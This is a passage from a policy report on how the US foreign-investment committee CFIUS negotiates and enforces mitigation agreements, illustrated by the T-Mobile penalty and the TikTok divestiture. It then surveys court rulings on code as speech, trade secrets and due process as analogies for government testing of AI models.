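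The committee examines the buyer and the business together. It asks whether a foreign government controls the buyer, whether the buyer has traded with sanctioned countries, and whether it has ties to anyone who might harm the United States. It also considers whether the engineer's company sells to the government, whether other suppliers could replace it, and whether export controls apply to its chips. The statute lists ten kinds of factor and allows any others that the President or the committee thinks appropriate, so the engineer can't tell from the list whether her deal will pass.

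If a risk remains after the review, CFIUS opens an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. It investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025. Cases that closed during investigation took 83 days on average.

Since December 2024, CFIUS staff have been able to give companies as little as three business days to respond to proposed mitigation terms during a review, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority*. Companies that need longer can ask to withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the review period. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51. In most cases, CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted time to consider CFIUS's terms. This makes the statutory deadlines much less firm in the hardest cases. The deadlines also pause when government funding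 lapses, as they did from 1 October to 12 November 2025.

Before signing, CFIUS must judge that the agreement deals with the risk effectively, and must consider whether officials can verify compliance over the long term. After signing, it clears the deal. If CFIUS can't find adequate terms, or the companies reject its terms, it can refer the case to the President, who must announce the decision publicly. The President can block the deal only if there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security, and if other laws, apart from the President's emergency economic powers, are inadequate to deal with the threat.

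### Why companies sign

A company that refuses the terms will usually lose the deal. Presidents issued only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, largely because companies tend to give up before a case reaches the president. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no terms that would resolve the risk or proposed terms they would not accept. The published figures do not include foreign buyers who expected burdensome terms and never made an offer.

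By the time CFIUS proposes terms, the engineer has agreed on a price and may need the money, while the committee loses little by waiting. She could hold out for a presidential decision, and a buyer could then go to court, as the Chinese-owned company Ralls did over its wind farms. Both options are slow and public, whereas the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with a few exceptions.

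CFIUS can also impose conditions without the companies' consent. It can set interim conditions while it studies a deal, as it did for two notices in 2025, and can impose conditions when companies abandon a deal. But for a company that wants to close its deal, the main pressure to accept conditions is commercial.

Most companies that file are cleared without an agreement. The table combines CFIUS's counts of notices and its figures for 2024 and 2025 with figures for earlier years from Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

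| Year | Notices | Cleared with mitigation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 41 | 14% |
| 2023 | 233 | 35 | 15% |
| 2024 | 209 | 16 | 8% |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 | 7% |

The share halved in 2024, before the Trump administration announced in February 2025 that it wanted fewer open-ended agreements. A broader count, which includes interim measures and conditions on abandoned deals, was 25 notices, or about 12 per cent, in both 2024 and 2025. It is unclear from these figures whether deals had become safer or the committee had become more willing to clear them without terms.

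### What an agreement requires

CFIUS does not publish its agreements, but GAO examined 19 of them. The sample was too small to represent the rest.

| Requirement | Agreements out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Appoint people who meet set criteria | 17 |
| Give officials access to inspect the company | 16 |
| Adopt particular policies or procedures | 11 |
| Hire an outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

A CFIUS mitigation agreement can require a company to appoint a security officer, who handles daily compliance and reports suspected violations to the government. One company had 14 days to nominate an officer, who had to be a US citizen living in the country, hold no other nationality and be able to qualify for a Secret-level clearance. Some agreements also require a security director, who sits on the board and checks that its strategic decisions comply with the agreement. The company pays the people in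 both posts, whose duties include reporting on it, and government officials interview and approve the candidates.

Other terms restrict what the foreign owner can learn. One agreement in the sample required a policy on what the American company could tell its buyer, and another required a security plan to keep protected data away from the foreign parent. If the German manufacturer bought her company, the engineer might have to store her chip designs on a separate network and get approval before a German colleague visited.

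An agreement can also affect the company's dealings with suppliers and customers. CFIUS lists terms that allow only authorised vendors to supply certain products, or require a company to vet contracts before outsiders get access to its systems or data. Other terms allow a company to move stored data only if it has notified the government and officials have not objected. The previous year's list included a requirement to notify the government before agreeing to collaborate with people in certain countries.

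Some terms limit ordinary business decisions. A company may have to keep supplying the government for a set period, consult officials before certain decisions, and give the government rights if the company leaves a line of business. The foreign owner may need approval to increase its stake. At the end of 2022, almost half of the agreements the Defense Department monitored were assurances of supply. The four supply agreements in GAO's sample were fairly simple, requiring the company to keep making the product and tell the government about developments that might affect production. Data security agreements were usually more complicated because they added technical restrictions.

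Agreements generally have no end date. The law requires officials to review them periodically and end those no longer needed, for instance because the foreign owner has sold its stake. CFIUS terminated 23 agreements in 2025, about a tenth of those in force when the year began, which is a far higher rate than for patent secrecy orders.

### Monitors, site visits and staff

A third-party auditor checks whether a company complied during a set period, while a third-party monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government. One company in GAO's sample had to replace some of its software, and a monitor inspected the work on site. Another had to commission an initial audit, after which officials could demand one every year.

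The company chooses and pays the outside monitor, but government officials can reject the nominee and comment on the monitoring plan. This gives the government expert help without adding to its payroll, but the monitor's income depends on the company it is supposed to watch. Some agreements require safeguards against conflicts of interest, or disclosure of them, though a monitor may still hesitate to anger a client. The Treasury told GAO that it planned to use more of its own staff and rely less on outside monitors. Defense officials thought the whole committee should make that decision.

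Officials also visit companies themselves. They agree on an agenda in advance, then interview executives and junior staff, inspect records, and test who can enter restricted rooms or log in to protected systems. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. After one visit, officials told the company to rewrite a policy and change its training.

The number of agreements in force rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 at the end of 2022, and staffing did not keep up. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but officers had about 27 each. Energy officials sometimes declined to take the lead on agreements in their own field because they lacked staff. Treasury officials thought a company should generally get a visit at least once a year, but many got one about every three years.

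| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and conditions in force at year end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |

Inspectors would visit each company about once every six years at the 2025 rate if visits were spread evenly. In practice, officials concentrate on complex or troublesome cases, and simple ones may need no visit. The autumn shutdown disrupted the committee for about a month and a half, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026). That disruption was too short to explain a fall of almost half.

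GAO made five recommendations, all of which the Treasury accepted, and has since recorded three as complete. The committee has agreed to consider every two years whether each agreement should end, the Treasury has documented the purpose of its monitoring staff, and the agencies now meet twice a year to discuss staffing. Two recommendations were still open at GAO's last update, in 2025. The Treasury had not finished analysing how many monitoring staff it needed, and the committee had not adopted a written process for deciding when to penalise a violation. All the committee's members must agree before it can impose a penalty, and officials told GAO that the lack of a written process had delayed some cases.

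### Penalties and reopened cases

Most violations are minor, such as a late report, and happen while a company is still setting up its procedures. Officials often settle these with a plan to fix the problem or a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company if it offends again. CFIUS has sent only a letter even to a company that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property.

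For serious breaches the committee can impose a civil fine. Before 2023 it had announced only two in nearly 50 years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). Its website now describes nine:

| Year | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
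| 2019 | $750,000 | Failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Missing the deadline for the foreign owner to sell its stake |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Missing a similar deadline at another company |
| 2023 | $990,000 | Twice failing to keep a statement of foreign ownership on a website |
| 2024 | $1.25 million | Five false statements to CFIUS, including forged documents and signatures |
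| 2024 | $8.5 million | Losing the security director when majority shareholders removed all the independent directors |
| 2024 | $18 million | Failing to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary |
| 2024 | $60 million | Failing to prevent, and promptly report, unauthorised access to data (T-Mobile) |

The list is incomplete, since the committee's annual reports record four penalties in 2023 and five in 2024. The report for 2025 mentions none, but Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* cautions that this does not prove there were none.

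The Treasury Department's *Penalty Provisions, Provision of Information, Negotiation of Mitigation Agreements, and Other Procedures* (2024), a rule that took effect in December 2024, raised the penalty limits. The maximum for each false statement to CFIUS rose from $250,000 to $5 million, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Treasury Amendments to CFIUS Procedures and Enforcement Authorities* (2024). The company that made five false statements paid the old maximum of $1.25 million, which would have been $25 million under the new rule.

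The maximum penalty for breaching a mitigation agreement used to be $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It is now $5 million, the value of the transaction or the value of the violator's stake in the business, whichever is greatest. The change therefore matters most for small deals and for companies that have grown since the investment. The new limit doesn't apply to agreements signed before it took effect.

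The rule also expanded the committee's power to demand information, including by subpoena, from the companies and from third parties. A company that receives a penalty notice has 20 business days to ask CFIUS to reconsider, so its first appeal goes to the body that proposed the fine.

CFIUS can also seek a court injunction or require a company to file its future covered deals for up to five years. Its most drastic remedy is to reopen a case it has cleared, which could end in new terms or a forced sale. It can do that over a breach only if the agency monitoring the agreement certifies that the breach was material and the committee finds that no other remedy is adequate. The second condition protects companies from losing a business over a small mistake. CFIUS can also reopen a case if a company gave it false or incomplete information that mattered to the review.

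### T-Mobile

T-Mobile US signed its agreement in 2018 while seeking approval to merge with Sprint, a rival mobile network. Deutsche Telekom, a German company, would own a large part of the combined business. CFIUS approved the merger subject to the agreement, according to Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response*, and the $23 billion deal closed in 2020.

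CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, while combining the two companies, T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate them and limit any harm. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but did not publish what the data was or how the violations had caused harm.

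Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024) reports that T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. The company said the data had never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". Total Telecom's *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* adds that the data went to the wrong law enforcement agency, and that T-Mobile denied any data breach or malicious activity.

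The two accounts conflict on whether T-Mobile reported the incidents in time, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without seeing the agreement's deadlines. Both may be right about the data, because requests from investigators can reveal whom they are watching, and sending them to the wrong agency could do harm even if no criminal or foreign spy saw them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Deutsche Telekom obtained the data. The committee had agreed to the merger on conditions meant to deal with foreign ownership, and it used those conditions to punish what the company described as a technical failure.

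CFIUS sent T-Mobile a penalty notice in 2023 and announced the $60 million penalty on 14 August 2024, more than three years after the last incident. The penalty was the largest in the committee's history but only about 0.3 per cent of the merger price. T-Mobile worked with the committee to improve its compliance.

CFIUS could name T-Mobile because the company had already disclosed its agreement. The other eight penalty descriptions on the committee's website do not name the company, so neither the public nor a company negotiating its own terms can compare the penalty with the underlying agreement.

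## How companies resisted CFIUS terms: TikTok and the 2025 policy change

A company that dislikes CFIUS's terms can usually abandon its deal, but ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, had already completed the purchase that CFIUS objected to. It resisted a forced sale by offering to let an American company inspect TikTok's software before Americans could use it. The government rejected the offer after two years of talks.

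### The 2020 divestment order

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video-sharing app, in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the following year. CFIUS sent ByteDance a questionnaire in 2019. On 1 August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not adequately reduce the national security risks and referred the case to the President, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024). Two weeks later President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up everything it used to run TikTok in the United States.

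The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) later set out two main concerns. The first was that China could demand the data TikTok collected, because Chinese law generally requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. This data included American users' precise locations, their private messages, and details of phone contacts who did not use the app. The second was that China could secretly influence which videos Americans saw, because ByteDance maintained the recommendation algorithm in China.

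ByteDance challenged the order in court in November 2020. Both sides then asked the court to pause the case, and the government did not enforce the order while they negotiated.

### The draft agreement and Project Texas

ByteDance submitted its final draft on 23 August 2022. Two sworn statements in the U.S. Supreme Court case papers (2024) describe the draft in detail. In one, David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, explained why the government had rejected it. In the other, Christopher Simkins, who had represented the department on CFIUS, defended it on TikTok's behalf.

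The draft put TikTok's American service under a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. The US government would approve its three directors, who could have no ties to ByteDance and would owe the government a legal duty. But the subsidiary would still belong to TikTok's American company, and ByteDance would hold two of the five seats on that company's board.

Oracle, an American software company, would store US users' personal data on its own servers. Some data could still go to ByteDance, including anything users had made public and scrambled usernames and phone numbers, which TikTok needed to route traffic.

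ByteDance would keep writing the code, but Oracle would have to inspect the code and every update before compiling them and releasing them to Americans. A second firm would check Oracle's inspections, and a monitor and two auditors would check compliance with the rest of the agreement. TikTok would pay for all of this.

If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could order a "temporary stop" to the service, which had to take effect within three days. Simkins knew of no other CFIUS agreement that let the government impose such a drastic remedy on its own.

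TikTok put parts of the plan into practice without waiting for a signature. It called the effort Project Texas, which ABC News' *Justice Dept. claims TikTok collected US user views on issues like abortion* describes as a $1.5 billion plan. TikTok created the new subsidiary in May 2022, three months before the final draft.

### Inspecting two billion lines of code

In 2022 ByteDance told officials that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines. Windows has about 50 million. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if ByteDance changed nothing. ByteDance updated the code regularly, so Newman concluded that a perfect review was impossible.

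Simkins called the comparison with Windows misleading, because the 2 billion lines included the software on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had only 18.6 million lines, less than 1 per cent of the total. The draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review, or about 11 million lines a day, which is six times the pace in Oracle's estimate. But people would read only selected passages, while automated tools would scan the rest and compare any open-source code with the public originals. After the first review, Oracle would concentrate on ByteDance's changes.

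The two estimates seem to be for different kinds of review. Oracle might well finish a standard industry review in 180 days, but such a review is more likely than a line-by-line reading to miss something a skilled intelligence agency has hidden.

The draft kept each update out of the American service until Oracle had reviewed it, so a slow review would have left Americans with an older version of TikTok, including any security flaws the update was meant to fix. Oracle would therefore have been under pressure to hurry.

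Some risks depend on how employees use a feature, which an inspector cannot learn from the code. TikTok employees could manually promote a video, a practice known as "heating", without viewers knowing, and they could use the same feature to promote a dance video or Chinese propaganda. Simkins answered that the new subsidiary would have to approve each promotion campaign, and that Oracle and the monitor would check the campaigns against written policies. These checks would work only if the subsidiary's staff were willing to refuse ByteDance, which officials doubted.

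### Trusting ByteDance between inspections

Newman argued that every mitigation agreement needs "a baseline level of trust", because officials cannot watch a company every day, but that they need less trust when the terms are easy to check. If a Chinese company invested in a business near a military base, CFIUS could keep Chinese citizens off the site, put a guard at the entrance, and have someone check the logbook and camera footage. At TikTok, a monitor might see data leaving for China but be unable to tell a legitimate transfer from a harmful one.

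ByteDance had also given officials reasons to distrust it. *Forbes* reported in December 2022 that the company had fired four internal auditors for improperly tracking journalists through their IP addresses. The agreement was unsigned, so the tracking did not violate it, but Newman thought the episode showed how much access ByteDance's staff still had after the subsidiary was set up. He also doubted that ByteDance would honour the agreement if Chinese law required otherwise.

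Simkins accepted for the sake of argument that ByteDance posed a high threat. He thought the draft agreement would still work because the government could rely on Oracle, which would control the servers and could block suspicious traffic. This is a good answer to the fear that ByteDance would take the data. But his conclusion depended on the agreement being "implemented as written", and officials doubted that it would be.

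They also disagreed about the power to suspend the service. Newman objected that it covered only a list of specific violations, and that ByteDance could go to court at several stages before the app stopped. Simkins pointed out that the list included running unreviewed code and breaking the rules on access to personal data, and that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred. That is a strong power, but officials could use it only against violations that they or the monitors had noticed.

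Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because the government blacked out large parts of Newman's statement. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted the government's assessment, treating the disagreement over the draft as a matter of judgement rather than fact.

### How the talks ended

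In April 2024, TikTok's lawyers complained that CFIUS had started backing away from negotiations in August 2022 "for reasons that have never been explained" (Axios, 2024). Newman's statement lists meetings about source code in September 2022, a request for missing documents in October and further questions in January 2023. But when ByteDance asked for a meeting in late November, officials replied that the draft was still under review. Both accounts can be true if officials kept asking questions after they stopped negotiating.

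On 6 March 2023 officials told the company that they would accept only a sale of the American business, with development of the code and algorithm moved out of China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the demand that month, and TikTok's lawyers protested to officials about leaks, according to Fortune (2024). In Newman's view, CFIUS's duty of confidentiality ended when it referred the case to the President in 2020. By negotiating after a presidential order, ByteDance may have lost the confidentiality that companies have earlier in the process.

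### The 2024 law and the joint venture

A House committee then approved a divestiture bill 50 to 0 in March 2024, according to its report in the U.S. Supreme Court papers. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, argued that supporters of mitigation had overlooked TikTok's "long track record of deceit". President Biden signed the bill into law on 24 April.

The law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The committee's report gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. A sale qualified only if he found that it ended Chinese control and ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm. China had banned the algorithm's export, so ByteDance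 could not simply include it in a sale.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump kept postponing its enforcement. ByteDance and a group of investors signed a deal in December and closed it on 22 January 2026, just before the latest deadline, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026). The deal closed a year after the ban was supposed to start.

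ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the new joint venture, just under the 20 per cent threshold for foreign control in the House committee's report. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX each took 15 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold another 30.1 per cent. The table compares the 2022 draft with the venture's terms, as reported by Axios in *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) and by Chain Store Age.

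| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's share of the US operation | All of it | 19.9 per cent |
| Board | Three government-approved directors with no ties to ByteDance | Seven directors, most of them American, including TikTok's chief executive |
| US user data | On Oracle's servers | On Oracle's servers |
| Algorithm | ByteDance develops it, and the subsidiary trains it in Oracle's cloud | The venture retrains it on US data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud |
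| Source code | Oracle inspects it, and another firm checks Oracle's work | The venture reviews it with Oracle's help |

Fortune (2026) observed that the result closely resembles the plan ByteDance proposed years earlier. The main change is ownership, so officials no longer have to trust a ByteDance subsidiary to restrain its parent, but someone still has to inspect the code as it changes. TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States.

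Oracle's position is more awkward than it was under the draft agreement, because it now owns part of the company whose compliance it audits and one of its executives sits on that company's board.

ByteDance lost control of the American business but will keep earning money from it. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, which Axios considered extremely low.

### The America First Investment Policy

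Most mitigation agreements demand much less than TikTok's draft did, but they can still burden a company for years because they usually have no end date and the company pays for the monitoring. President Trump addressed these burdens in the White House's *America First Investment Policy*, a memorandum of 21 February 2025. He promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, including China, and wrote that agreements should generally consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time".

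The lawyers Bialos, Faulk and colleagues read this as an effort to minimise open-ended agreements (*President Trump Issues “America First Investment Policy” Presidential Memorandum*). The memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so they cannot use it to demand release from old agreements.

A one-time action works well when it removes the risk permanently, such as when a company sells a sensitive subsidiary. It works less well for software that the foreign owner keeps updating, because inspecting one version reveals little about the next year's. If officials cannot keep inspecting such a product, they have to accept the risk or block the investment. The memorandum leans towards blocking when the investors are Chinese. It commits the government to using CFIUS to restrict their investments in technology and other strategic sectors, and to limiting foreign adversaries'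 access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". Yet the TikTok venture, which closed eleven months after the memorandum, still relies on continuing code reviews.

The policy has had little visible effect on existing agreements. CFIUS ended 23 of them in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. It also signed slightly fewer new ones, but Pillsbury attributes the lower mitigation figures partly to lapses in government funding. The President prohibited two deals in 2025, including Suirui International's purchase of Jupiter Systems, which Suirui had already completed and had to give up.

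The Treasury has made more progress on how it reviews deals. In 2025 it created an Office of Research and Analysis, whose scientists and engineers give CFIUS its own technical expertise. It also began a pilot programme that collects information from investors in allied countries before they file. The Treasury expects to introduce the full fast-track process in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Vetting investors in advance may help officials decide whom to trust, but it will not speed up their inspections of software.

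## What the courts have allowed

No American court has ruled on a law that makes developers submit AI models for testing, because Congress has not passed one. The closest rulings concern encryption code, an article about the hydrogen bomb, a video app, pesticide data, wind farms, a junkyard and hotel registers. They draw on the Constitution's protections for speech, property and fair procedure, and on its ban on unreasonable searches.

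### Code as speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A licence requirement for software can be a prior restraint. Judges also ask why the government is restricting speech. If it objects to the message, the rule faces strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. If it has another aim, such as protecting intelligence gathering, the rule faces intermediate scrutiny and must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

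Phil Karn, the engineer who wanted to export a floppy disk of encryption code already printed in a book, lost under the test that is easier for the government to meet in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code was speech but found that officials were restricting the disk for what it could do on a computer. Karn argued that the control was pointless because foreigners could already get the same code. Richey refused to examine that argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. Karn's best point was that anyone abroad could type in the code from the book. But he had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk, so Richey thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently.

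The decision has little force today. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption exports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial court then ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the book differed as a means of producing a working encryption system. Before the court ruled, the rules of January 2000 allowed the code to be exported, and Karn let the court dismiss the case. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

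Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. He used Snuffle to show how to build encryption from a hash function. The State Department demanded a licence even for his academic paper on the method, but dropped that demand four months after he sued.

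In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. That made the export licence a prior restraint. The judges tested it against three safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

1. The restraint may last only for a brief, specified period.
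2. A court must be able to review it quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove its case there.

The Commerce Department's rules failed. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An exporter could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The exporter could not challenge the final decision in court. The standard for refusal was so vague that officials could reject almost any application.

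Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He thought Bernstein could challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work. Judge Bright joined the majority but accepted Nelson's point about the code's function.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the ruling is not a precedent. Popular accounts often cite it as the one that made code speech without mentioning the withdrawal. The larger panel never heard the case. After the January 2000 rules came out, the court returned the case to the original three judges, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. He continued to challenge the new rules until 2003, when a trial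 judge dismissed the case because the government had promised not to enforce several parts of them. His press release on the dismissal, cr.yp.to's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), counts four court victories, apparently including the withdrawn ruling.

The surviving precedent is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on its control list, although he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expression. The appeals court reversed, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

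The Sixth Circuit would consider the code's function later, when weighing the government's reasons for the rule. The government would have to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce it, though national security could still outweigh free speech. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. Junger explained in a comment on LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he then settled rather than risk his victory.

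The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* settles that source code gets some First Amendment protection in the four states the circuit covers, including Ohio, where the engineer with the encryption chip works. Courts elsewhere also cite the ruling, for example in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*. No appeals ruling still in force decides whether the encryption controls were lawful.

### Are models speech?

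Source code is a weak analogy for model weights, which are more like a compiled program. The judges protected code because programmers read it to learn ideas, and nobody can read a file of weights that way. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to that protection than a company that sells access to a chatbot, but no higher court has decided either case.

Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use it in their own speech. Peter Salib argued the following year that the output is not protected speech, because no person is communicating it. Even if the output is protected, a test of whether a model can break into computers is easier to defend than a rule about which opinions its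 output may contain.

The export rules already make some allowance for free expression by exempting published software, although encryption is subject to special rules. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the exemption gave Anthropic a plausible defence against the June 2026 order.

### When security outweighed speech

In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical passages. The magazine argued that the information was already public, but Warren said the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. He accepted that nobody could use it to build a bomb in a basement, but he was worried that it might help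 a medium-sized country build one sooner.

Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the magazine's rights, perhaps only for a time, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically prohibits disclosing the kind of data the article contained. The government had no comparable statute in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

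Other newspapers then published the information, and the government dropped the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *The Progressive* ran the article that November. Diffie and Landau think the government dropped the case because it was virtually certain to lose on appeal. At the time, however, many in the press feared that the appeals courts would agree with Warren. Because no appeals court ruled, other judges don't have to follow his order.

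The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. An AI model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would fit his reasoning better than encryption did, because the possible harm is large and irreversible. But while Warren could read the article and compare it with public documents, a judge asked to stop a model's release would depend on the testers to show how much the model adds to what people can already find.

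In January 2025, one week after hearing arguments, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned in the United States. The ruling binds every American court. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law affected speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China, a concern unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had found that the law would survive even strict scrutiny.

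TikTok's strongest argument was that the government also feared Chinese manipulation of the videos, which is a concern about content. The Supreme Court avoided that question by finding that Congress would have passed the law over concerns about data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral. The court also stressed that its decision was narrow. An American-owned AI developer could point out that the case depended on a foreign adversary's control of the company.

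### Trade secrets and takings

Testers may need to see a developer's weights, training methods or unpublished research, all of which can be trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before it could sell a pesticide. It objected when the agency gained the power to publish some of the data and to use it in judging competitors' applications. The court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

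| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Use and disclosure on terms set out in the law | No |

For the middle period, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the agency from using the data. The court reasoned that since 1978 the company had known the terms and chosen to accept them in return for permission to sell.

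A company that must accept the terms to sell its product may not feel it has a choice. The Supreme Court gave that objection some weight in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the government could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of letting him sell the rest. The Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. But it left *Monsanto* in place for hazardous products such as pesticides, and that decision is still good law. Whether a court would treat a frontier model like a pesticide or like raisins is an open question.

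A confidential test would probably not be a taking, because Monsanto's claim concerned what the agency did with its data after receiving it. The government would risk a takings claim if it promised secrecy and then shared what it learned with a rival. Courts usually treat official carelessness as negligence rather than a taking, so a developer whose weights were stolen from the testers' computers might struggle to recover their value unless Congress had provided for it. Inventors under secrecy orders, by contrast, have a statutory claim to compensation.

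### Notice and a chance to reply

In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range with restricted airspace. Ralls notified CFIUS only after closing the deal. President Obama ordered it to sell the projects, and the government did not show the company the evidence against it.

In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated Ralls's Fifth Amendment right to due process by depriving it of property without first giving it notice of the planned action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but not from reviewing whether he had used a fair procedure.

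The government's best argument was that Ralls had caused its own loss by buying the wind farms before filing with CFIUS. The court answered that Ralls had acquired full property rights under state law, and that the possibility of a later review did not cancel them. The ruling still binds CFIUS, and it has wide effect because since 2018 companies have been able to challenge the committee only in the D.C. Circuit. But Ralls never won the right to keep its wind farms, and it settled in 2015 after the case went back to the lower court.

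Seeing the unclassified evidence does little for a company if the government's real reason is secret. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained few details, so a developer that received a similar letter could cite *Ralls* and demand more information. The government could reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, a principle the Supreme Court adopted in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). That reply is weaker if an export order also forces a product off the American market. No court has settled how *Ralls* applies to such an order.

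### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1982 police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They searched the yard under a state inspection law and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987). It held that the government may inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, warrantless inspections are necessary to serve that interest, and the law limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

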